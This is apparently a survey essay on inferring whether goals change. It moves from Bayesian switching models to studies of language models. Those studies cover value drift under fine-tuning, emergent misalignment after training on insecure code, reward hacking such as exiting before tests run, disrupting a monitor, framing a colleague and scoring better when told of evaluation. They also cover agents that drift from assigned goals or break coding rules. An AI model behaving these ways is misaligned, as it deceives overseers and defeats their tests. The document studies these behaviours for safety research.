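They also applied it to an online game from 2005, in which players traded imaginary stocks in rival technologies and could see how many people were searching for each one. They used the search counts in place of prices and the average trading prices in place of purchases. For two wireless technologies, Wi-Fi and WiMAX, a fixed utility function fitted the data from April 1 to 17, but none fitted the whole period from April 1 to 29. A single jump on April 18, which raised the value of WiMAX alone, explained the rest of the data. Aprem and Krishnamurthy link the jump to Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip.

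That is one match, found after the fact, and a caption in the same paper gives a Wi-Fi product as the cause instead. Even if the announcement was the cause, the players' goal probably hadn't changed. They presumably wanted to win all along, and the news changed what they believed about WiMAX.

### How fast old evidence loses value

An observer who doesn't know whether the goal has changed can still work out how much an old observation is worth. Suppose the goal flips between two options with a fixed *switch probability* h at each observation. If the goal is the same as it was k observations ago with probability p, then after one more observation that probability is (1 − h)p + h(1 − p). The distance from ½ thus shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2h each time, which gives

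$$P(\text{same goal after } k) = \tfrac12\bigl(1 + (1-2h)^k\bigr).$$

| Observations since | h = 0.01 | h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 50 | 68% | 95% |
| 200 | 51% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 57% |

These figures include goals that changed and changed back. The chance that a goal has not changed at all in k observations is smaller, (1 − h)^k, which is only 13% for h = 0.01 and k = 200. This is the better guide if the agent has many possible goals and would rarely return to an old one.

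Old evidence quickly loses value compared with new evidence. If h = 0.01, an observer who was certain of the goal 50 observations ago has odds of about 2.1 to 1 on it today. A single new choice is worth more, because it moves an observer from even odds to 2.7 to 1. Past certainty becomes worth less than one new choice after 39 observations at h = 0.01, and after 386 at h = 0.001.

### An observer who expects change

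Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the rule for an observer who takes this into account. Before each observation, the observer allows for the possibility that the goal has just flipped. If the log-odds were L after the last observation, they are now

$$\psi(L) = L + \ln\Bigl(\tfrac{1-h}{h} + e^{-L}\Bigr) - \ln\Bigl(\tfrac{1-h}{h} + e^{L}\Bigr),$$

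and the observer adds the evidence from the new choice to this number. Near even odds, the adjustment multiplies L by 1 − 2h. When L is large, ψ levels off at ln((1 − h)/h). An observer with h = 0.01 therefore never enters an observation with odds above 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats, however long the agent has behaved the same way.

Because of this cap, the observer recovers quickly from a reversal. At 0.46 nats per choice, it takes about ten choices to get from 99 to 1 back to even odds, and slightly fewer with the adjustment. Even a tiny h makes recovery much faster than assuming a fixed goal. Recovery takes about 15 choices with h = 0.001, where the cap is 999 to 1, and about 30 with h = 0.000001.

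People seem to do something similar. Glaze and colleagues showed volunteers a series of stars on a screen and asked which of two triangles each star came from. The source switched at rates the experimenters never disclosed. The volunteers relied less on earlier stars when the source switched more often, though they adjusted imperfectly.

An observer who expects change does worse while the goal is stable, because its confidence can't grow past the cap. The disadvantage is greatest when each observation carries little evidence. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, find that how well an observer can do depends on how much information arrives between changes. At h = 0.01, the two-option agent keeps each preference for 100 choices on average, which yields 46 nats. At h = 0.2 it keeps each preference for only five choices,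 which yields 2.3 nats, and no method could follow such an agent with much confidence.

### Which assumptions wear off

Two observers who agree about h but start with different beliefs about the agent's initial goal soon come to agree. Chigansky (2006) calculated how fast in *Stability of the nonlinear filter for slowly switching Markov chains*. One of his examples has the same form as the two-option agent, with a hidden state that flips between two values and observations that are wrong with a fixed probability. If flips are rare, the gap between the observers' probabilities eventually shrinks at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here 0.46 nats per choice, so it falls by a factor of about 100 every ten choices.

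The result holds for any starting beliefs, even certainty of the wrong goal. If h is above zero, an observer who was certain that the agent preferred B must, after one step, give some probability to the agent now preferring A, and evidence can then outweigh the starting belief.

Beliefs about h itself don't wear off in this way, because each choice is evidence about the current goal but only a change, or a long period without one, says much about h. Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments*, show how an observer can learn it. If the observer could see the goal directly and had counted a changes in n opportunities, its estimate would be

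$$\hat h = \frac{a + a_0}{n + a_0 + b_0},$$

where a₀ and b₀ describe its prior, as if it had already seen a₀ changes and b₀ non-changes. Compare an observer with a₀ = 1 and one with a₀ = 0.01, both with b₀ = 1. After 50 changes in 1,000 opportunities, both estimate h at about 0.05. After no changes in 1,000, the first estimates 0.001 and the second 0.00001. The evidence rules out frequent change, but the hundredfold difference comes from their priors. It hardly affects what they think the agent wants while they are watching, but if they stop watching for 1,000 steps, one will be 57% sure that the goal is the same and the other 99% sure.

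In reality, the observer sees only choices, so it must consider every combination of current goal and number of past changes. In simulations where each observation carried about 0.5 nats and the true h was 0.05, Radillo and colleagues found that an observer who had to learn h approached the accuracy of one who knew it, but slowly. A wrong but close value of h did little harm. An observer who assumed h was 0.03 throughout did nearly as well as possible.

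Radillo and colleagues conjecture that noise prevents the observer from ever learning h exactly. This seems to be wrong if the observer knows how noisy the choices are, as their observer does. The two-option agent repeats its previous choice 60.7% of the time if its goal never changes, and 59.6% of the time if h = 0.05. The share of repeats in an unlimited record would therefore reveal h, but in practice the difficulty is getting enough data. Learning h is easiest when the agent has changed its goal many times but has kept each goal for longer than the 10 to 20 choices it takes to notice a change.

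The rate of change, h, may also change. The model in *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* learns h and allows it to change, but has to assume a fixed probability that h changes. Learning that probability too would require a similar assumption about how that probability changes.

### How much of the record to keep

Many observers use a simpler rule and look only at recent behavior. Suppose an observer infers the two-option agent's preference from whichever option it picked more often in its last m choices:

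| Choices kept | Wrong while the goal is stable | Choices needed to register a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% of the time | 3 |
| 11 | 5% | 6 |
| 21 | 1% | 11 |
| 101 | almost never | 51 |

An observer who remembers only a few recent choices makes more mistakes by chance, but remembering more makes it slower to notice that a goal has changed. If the preference reverses once in 100 choices on average, keeping the last 11 choices works best of these options, and the observer is wrong about 10% of the time. If it reverses once in 1,000, keeping 21 is better, and the observer is wrong about 2% of the time, compared with 5% when keeping 101.

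The same trade-off applies to goals that drift. If the agent's preference moves by v per observation, the average of the last m observations lags behind by about vm/2, while the error from chance is about σ/√m, where σ measures the noise in one observation. The sum of the two is smallest when

$$m = (\sigma / v)^{2/3}.$$

Memory should therefore be about 4.6 times as long if the goal drifts a tenth as fast.

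Researchers have found the same exponent for learners whose rewards change. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) limits the total change in the arms' average rewards over T rounds to a *variation budget* V, and ties the smallest loss that a learner can guarantee to this budget. The budget can cover sudden jumps, slow drift or both. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) analyzes three ways to forget: starting afresh at regular intervals, keeping a sliding window, and gradually discounting old results. With K arms, the interval between fresh starts is

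$$K^{1/3}\,(T/V)^{2/3}.$$

For two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 126 rounds if V is 10 and 585 if V is 1. These learners see their own rewards, but an observer inferring someone else's goal does not see that agent's rewards, so the exact numbers don't apply to the observer. The formula also requires V in advance, and an observer who has never seen the agent's goal change has to assume a value for it, as with h.

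## Do the goals of AI models change during training?

A *checkpoint* is a copy of an AI model saved at one point in its training. Researchers can put the same questions to early and late checkpoints repeatedly without earlier tests affecting later answers, which they can't do with animals or people. This makes it much easier to find out when the model's behavior changed, but researchers still have to work out what the change implies about its goals.

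The studies in this section are about *large language models*, which write text one small piece, or *token*, at a time. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample answers. Developers often follow this with *preference optimization*, which makes the model more likely to give the preferred one of two answers, or with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score.

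Training may change a model's answers, or its behavior across many kinds of situations, without giving it a new goal. A model with a new goal should work toward a new outcome and try other means when the usual ones fail. Most experiments so far don't test whether models do this.

### Opinions and where they come from

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The researchers collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each question at every checkpoint. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92% of them. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average probabilities of the three stances.

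SFT changed these values early. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions, but the changes matched the opinions in the data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

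Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference optimization, using a popular dataset called UltraFeedback. The probability of a supportive answer changed as follows:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

They describe this as little or no drift. That seems too strong, because two of the changes on climate are larger than the rise in support for immigration that SFT on Alpaca produced.

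Still, Bhatia and colleagues explain the smaller changes convincingly. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. They therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, support in answers about immigration rose by 0.53 under DPO and by 0.15 under SIMPO. It didn't change under PPO, probably because PPO penalizes Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed more drift. So the stability under PPO came from the training method and doesn't show that the model held its opinion firmly.

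All of this evidence concerns the answers models give. A model that speaks in favor of immigration might not act accordingly if someone asked it to process visa applications. Part of the early change may also have nothing to do with opinions, because a pretrained model only continues text and first has to learn to answer questions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2026 that SFT also accounts for much of how larger models behave. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones. Scores were very similar on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, and a programming task where the model could cheat. The researchers had not expected this and warn against assuming it holds for other model families or later versions of Gemini. Similar average scores could also hide differences, for example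 if two models cheat equally often but in different circumstances.

Even when SFT is known to cause a trait, the examples responsible may be hard to find. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that removing examples with an undesirable trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. One trait it analyzed was a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

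In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with sample answers that all contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also began to say that AI should enslave humans and to give dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none before fine-tuning. The figure for GPT-4.1 was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

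Their control experiments rule out some simple explanations. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The same insecure code had no comparable effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply as well as their content.

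The training data doesn't have to involve programming either. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, it found misalignment rates of up to 40%, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on the same three subjects. Each rate is based on 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 prompts outside the training subject.

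That study also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's preference between fixed pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In every model, the preference shifted toward the misaligned answer on nine of the ten pairs set aside for validation. The average shifts were almost identical, at 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, although the model trained on finance had given noticeably more misaligned answers when it wrote its own. A model's preference between two given answers is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will answer freely. The test is also small, and the answers in the pairs all came from the model trained on medical advice.

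Betley and colleagues tested checkpoints of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten training steps to see how misalignment develops. For about 40 steps, models trained on secure code and models trained on insecure code changed in much the same way on questions about misalignment. After that, the log-probability of misaligned choices kept rising steadily in the insecure-code models and leveled off or fell in the secure-code models. The models' code had begun to differ before their other answers did. In this experiment, the broader misalignment appeared early but grew gradually, with no single step at which the model became misaligned.

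Besides answering a questionnaire differently, the fine-tuned models violated ethical norms more often in a text-based game and were more willing to deceive. Their conduct changed across situations, but Betley and colleagues describe the change as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". For example, telling a bored user to take expired medicine and praising Nazis serve no obvious common purpose.

### Models that learn to cheat

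*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit with a success signal before the tests run. This is closer to pursuing a goal, because the model finds a way to reach an outcome it has been rewarded for. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned such tricks during reinforcement learning also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests.

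In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models, since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training environments. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. In one version, they described three hacks to the models and told them not to use any, but most of the models learned to use them anyway. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented news articles, blog posts and other documents that described the hacks. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat without any hints, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

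The broader misalignment was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues trained each model twice, with only the random seed changed. These are the rates of misaligned behavior for the Olmo models that had read the documents:

| Model and run | Average over all tests | Betley and colleagues' questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
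| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

The model framed a colleague 65% of the time but gave harmful answers to only 2.5% of ordinary questions, so it doesn't seem to have acquired one malicious goal that governs everything it does. The totals should also be compared with those of models that had the same training in an environment where the hacks didn't work. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly toward misalignment even in that environment, so it is less clear how much of its misalignment score came from cheating.

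Golechha and colleagues found that training on the documents significantly increased misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic had found no such increase in its own model. Researchers who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have wrongly attributed the increases Golechha and colleagues saw to reinforcement learning.

The cheating alone doesn't show that the models pursue reward, because the environments offered the same three hacks throughout, and a model that had learned only those hacks would cheat just as often. Researchers could test this by removing the familiar hacks and adding a new one. A model that pursued reward should look for the new hack, while one that had learned only the old ones should go back to solving the task or fail.

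### New goals or old dispositions?

Another interpretation is that training brings out one of several dispositions the model already had, rather than creating these behaviors. A model trained on a great deal of human writing can imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning might make one of them more likely to appear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study cited by Betley and colleagues, supports this idea. It found that training on tasks such as insecure code strengthens an internal feature associated with a toxic persona, and that this feature then becomes active on unrelated questions.

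One can write this down in the same way as the models of mice that switch between goals. If disposition k has policy π_k and weight w_k in situation s, the model's behavior is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k w_k(s)\,\pi_k(a \mid s),$$

and fine-tuning changes mainly the weights. Suppose that a helpful character writes insecure code 5% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, every insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16, so five examples raise odds of one in a million to about even. This would explain why narrow training can have such broad effects. It also fits the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code, because then both characters would write it and the examples would not favor either one.

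However, the calculation predicts that the malicious character should have taken over completely after 6,000 examples, but 80% of GPT-4o's answers to the test questions were not misaligned. The numbers are only illustrative, because fine-tuning is not Bayesian updating, but the mismatch suggests that the weights depend heavily on the situation. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues found that their models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the format of computer code, as in training.

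Fine-tuning may also make a model forget its safety training and return to earlier behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report this tendency and call it *elasticity*. When they fine-tuned aligned models further, performance dropped quickly until the models had returned to something like their pretrained behavior, then declined much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that the pretraining text influences the model much more than the alignment examples because there is vastly more of it. On this account, more thorough alignment may reverse faster because it has moved the model further from where it started.

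Forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model that had never had safety training, and it became misaligned after training on insecure code but not on secure code. The misaligned dispositions could still come from pretraining.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions question by question. If fine-tuning just restored the pretrained model's behavior, both versions should do badly on the same questions. The average correlation was only about 0.30, both on 320 questions about harmful behavior and on 1,414 ordinary user questions, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation. Some of the pretrained model's behavior carries over, but most of the variation must come from other sources, including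 the fine-tuning data and noise in the scores.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training can bring out good dispositions as well as bad ones. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11 percentage points on average. In a related experiment with conversations from many fields, rewarding general helpfulness instead of these traits brought no significant gains, so the improvement came from what was rewarded rather than from the subject matter.

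These results again show a change in conduct, but they don't show that one underlying trait makes a model good or bad. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest version of that idea. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between different alignment evaluations was only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model that does better than others on one evaluation may well do worse on another.

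Even if dispositions explain the results, whether the model's goal has changed depends partly on how we describe it, as it did for the mouse in the labyrinth. In practice, it matters that tests might reveal an existing disposition before training brings it out. A model may also change its behavior under training while keeping an earlier preference.

### Recovering the reward used in training

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more direct approach. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to avoid toxic language. They had chosen the reward themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

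Their observer compares outputs from before and after training. It represents each output o by a list of numbers h(o), taken from inside the original model, and looks for weights w and a constant b such that

$$\hat R(o) = w^{\top} h(o) + b$$

is higher for the trained model's non-toxic outputs than for the original model's toxic ones. Ranking a pair the wrong way round costs twice as much as ranking it correctly gains. The rewards recovered in this way then classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

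These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers paired non-toxic outputs from after training with toxic ones from before, and so told the observer which difference mattered. An observer who didn't know the purpose of the training could not have chosen the pairs that way. The recovered rewards also classified sentences slightly better than the true reward did, so accuracy doesn't measure how closely the two agree. In the larger model, training hardly changed the behavior to be explained. On one set of prompts, the probability of toxic output fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

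The inferred reward was not unique, either. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of these classified about equally well while assigning quite different rewards. Some punished toxicity heavily, while others mostly rewarded its absence. They regard this variety as a strength, since a developer can choose among several plausible rewards. But for someone trying to infer the model's goal, it is the same ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described. Even a perfect inference would recover only the reward that the developers used in training, and a model can learn to avoid toxic words under such a reward without having the absence of toxicity as its goal.

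Observers can also look for changes inside the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. With simple tools, they could tell what subject the model had been trained on. That would help someone who has two checkpoints but no record of the training between them. But knowing that a model was trained on medical advice isn't enough to tell whether it now aims to help patients or harm them.

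### Does a test result carry over to the next checkpoint?

If a model gives no misaligned answers in 1,344 independent tries, an observer can be 95% confident that its true rate on such questions is below about 0.22%. This bound doesn't apply after further training, because the calculation assumes that all the answers come from the same policy. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that never mentioned enslaving anyone raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 20%.

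The observer could treat each round of training as another chance for the goal to change and estimate the switch probability h from earlier rounds, but would need many rounds with similar data because h depends on the training data. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure examples looked much alike, yet only the insecure ones caused broad misalignment. Even with many similar rounds, the outcome may vary by chance, as Olmo 7B's rates of 65% and 39% for framing a colleague show.

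Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Exchange. The answers with the most negative votes caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some.

A mathematical guarantee is possible if the two checkpoints are close enough. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their complete answers to a given set of prompts. By a result known as Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any kind of answer to those prompts can differ between the checkpoints by at most

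$$\sqrt{D/2}.$$

If the divergence D is 0.0002 nats, no rate can change by more than one percentage point. The limit rises to ten points at 0.02 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer restricts the change. The divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens.

The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which someone has measured the divergence. Betley and colleagues trained models that became misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. Two checkpoints could agree on every prompt without the trigger and behave very differently with it. A training method that penalizes divergence doesn't help much either, unless the penalty is strong. In Golechha and colleagues' first experiment, Olmo 7B's average misalignment was 4.3% with a small penalty and 4.0% without one.

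Without such a guarantee, an earlier test may still help to predict where problems will appear. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on a set of questions before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in its scores on those questions afterwards. But they fitted these predictions using scores from models that had already had the fine-tuning, so a developer using this method would still have to test the new model on some of the questions, though not all.

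Some kinds of training may make good test results last longer. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a model that had received their beneficial training lost 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 points on three broader alignment evaluations, while a model from before that training lost 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. This seems to conflict with the claim that more thorough alignment reverses faster, although the experiments measured different things. Jagadeesh and colleagues also point out that the earlier model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

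Passing the test at several checkpoints in a row is reassuring only if the behavior changes steadily. In some of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, a model learned to cheat, almost entirely stopped scoring, and then learned to cheat again more reliably. Someone who tested the model between those two periods of cheating might have concluded that the problem had gone away. Golechha and colleagues don't know why this happens.

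A developer who wants to make a claim about a new checkpoint therefore has to test that checkpoint. Even then, its scores are comparable with an earlier checkpoint's only if both models react to being tested in the same way. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their cheating models that it was being evaluated, it behaved better than when they told it to act well. The samples were small, and they are not confident that the effect is real. If it is, a later checkpoint could score better only because it recognizes tests better.

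## Do the goals of AI agents drift during use?

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed once people start using it. Its behavior can still change during a long task, because the weights only determine how the model responds to the text it receives, and that text keeps growing. An AI *agent* is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a function that buys stocks. What it does at each step depends on its *context*, which contains everything it can currently read:

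$$P(\text{action}) = \pi(\text{action} \mid \text{instructions},\ \text{history},\ \text{memory},\ \text{tools})$$

The instructions usually come from the developer, in a *system prompt*. The history is everything that users, tools and the agent itself have written so far. The memory consists of notes saved from earlier sessions. Training or fine-tuning changes the function π, whereas during use only its inputs change.

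Researchers who study AI agents use *goal drift* to mean behavior that departs from the assigned goal over time. This is looser than defining drift as a gradual change in the reward function, because it refers only to behavior and leaves open what the agent is trying to achieve.

### A simulated hedge fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated hedge fund. In each simulated quarter, the agent could look up companies' emissions and buy or sell stocks. The fast-growing stocks had high emissions and the clean ones grew slowly, so an agent could not maximize profits and minimize emissions at once. The researchers assigned the agent one of these goals, then exposed it to news articles and emails that favored the other. In one email, a pension fund complained that the environmental strategy was costing retirees money. None of the messages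 contained a direct instruction to change goals.

Arike and colleagues scored wrong purchases and failures to sell separately. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its assigned goal, and ψ the share of its final portfolio that consists of stocks that don't. The two scores compare a test run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier goal:

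$$\text{action drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}}), \qquad \text{inaction drift} = \max(0,\ \psi_{\text{test}} - \psi_{\text{baseline}})$$

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its action drift is 0.2. Neither score can be negative, so random variation between runs raises the average. An agent that spends 10 percentage points more on the right stocks than in its baseline run half the time, and 10 points less the other half, would average 0.05 without drifting.

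The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and each test used 20 random seeds. When the prompt simply gave profit as the goal, action drift after 30 steps of pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both above 0.9. When the goal was to minimize emissions, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that the stated goal was the agent's only one, and that it should completely ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. All the baseline runs used this stricter prompt, so some of the drift under the simpler prompt may come from its vaguer wording rather than from the pressure.

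In a second test, the system prompt gave low emissions as the final goal but told the agent to maximize profits until the fund reached $5 billion. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached this target, sell its high-emission stocks and buy clean ones. The first phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the next ten steps.

Drift increased with the length of the first phase in all four models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. The other models also made this mistake more often than they bought the wrong stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku made almost no wrong purchases but kept more and more of its old stocks.

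### Copying earlier behavior

Arike and colleagues considered three explanations for the drift. One was that the instructions lose influence as they get further away in the text. To test this, they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone doesn't explain the drift.

The second explanation was that the agent continues its own past behavior. The researchers kept the users' messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with random strings. The longer this history was, the more the agents drifted. But an agent that copies random strings buys nothing, so it gets the maximum drift score even though it isn't pursuing profit. The test therefore shows that agents imitate their history, but not that they adopt a goal from it. Most of the correlations with the original drift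 scores were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

To test the third explanation, that some agents are better at reminding themselves of the goal, the researchers had models continue runs started by other models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made some wrong purchases when it continued a run by GPT-4o mini. Again, most of the individual differences were not significant.

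### Newer models and inherited histories

These results describe models from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps of pressure.

Many of the tested models drifted from their assigned goal when they took over from a weaker agent. Each model received the complete record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, then continued for ten steps under the same system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned consistently to the assigned goal. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have given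 different results.

Some of the other models seemed to identify the goal correctly. After the goal switched from reducing emissions to making a profit, they put each new quarterly budget into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held. Unclear instructions were part of the problem for GPT-5-mini, which followed the goal consistently only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks already in the portfolio.

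In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt to make it look as if it had called for low emissions from the start, and left the rest of the history unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it could reason first. Nearly every run followed one goal or the other completely.

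Models inherited less drift in a simulated emergency room, where their assigned goal was to see insured patients first but they were pressured to see the sickest first. When the newer models took over a drifting run there, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues think drift was weaker mainly because the task was simpler, but they ran each test with only five seeds.

### Coding agents that prefer security

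An agent may also depart from its instructions because of a preference it acquired in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in random order, along with a rule such as leaving user records un-anonymized so that other teams could use them. Comments in the code argued against the rule. In other runs, the rule required the opposite and the comments argued against that.

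GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule when the comments favored privacy, but almost never when the comments favored usefulness. GPT-5 mini also showed a strong asymmetry between speed and security. When it was told to skip a security check to save time, it complied at first, but from the ninth request on it broke the rule in every run. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end can't explain the increase. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite asymmetry on privacy, exposing user data under pressure.

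The history had made an existing preference more influential, so the agents did not need a new goal to behave as they did. Some may also have changed their beliefs about what their employer wanted. The strongest comments were mandatory notices that auditors had found a critical problem and that the old practice had to stop immediately. A human programmer who found such a notice might reasonably assume that the rule was out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same difficulty for military agents, whose evaluators have no standard way to tell goal drift from a sensible change of priorities after new intelligence.

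Not all the violations were deliberate, either. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule about storing passwords in the code more and more often, even without pressure. Saebo and colleagues had another model look for intentional violations, and it found none in these runs. The agents may have become worse at following the rule, which would be a change in skill rather than in goals.

### Preferences stored in memory

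Stored memory can affect an agent's behavior long after the original conversation has ended. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or thrift, on tasks where those traits shouldn't matter. For instance, a user's thrift when shopping might lead the agent to choose cheaper settings for a company's backups. Across eight models, such notes made the agent choose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. Filtering the notes for relevance did not fully solve the problem.

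The notes can also change, because agents often summarize their memory to save space. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can distort the strength of a preference. "Prefers the cheaper hotel if both are good" could become "prefers cheap hotels" and eventually "wants the cheapest hotel". An agent that followed its latest notes exactly would then depart from the user's original request.

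### Character in long conversations

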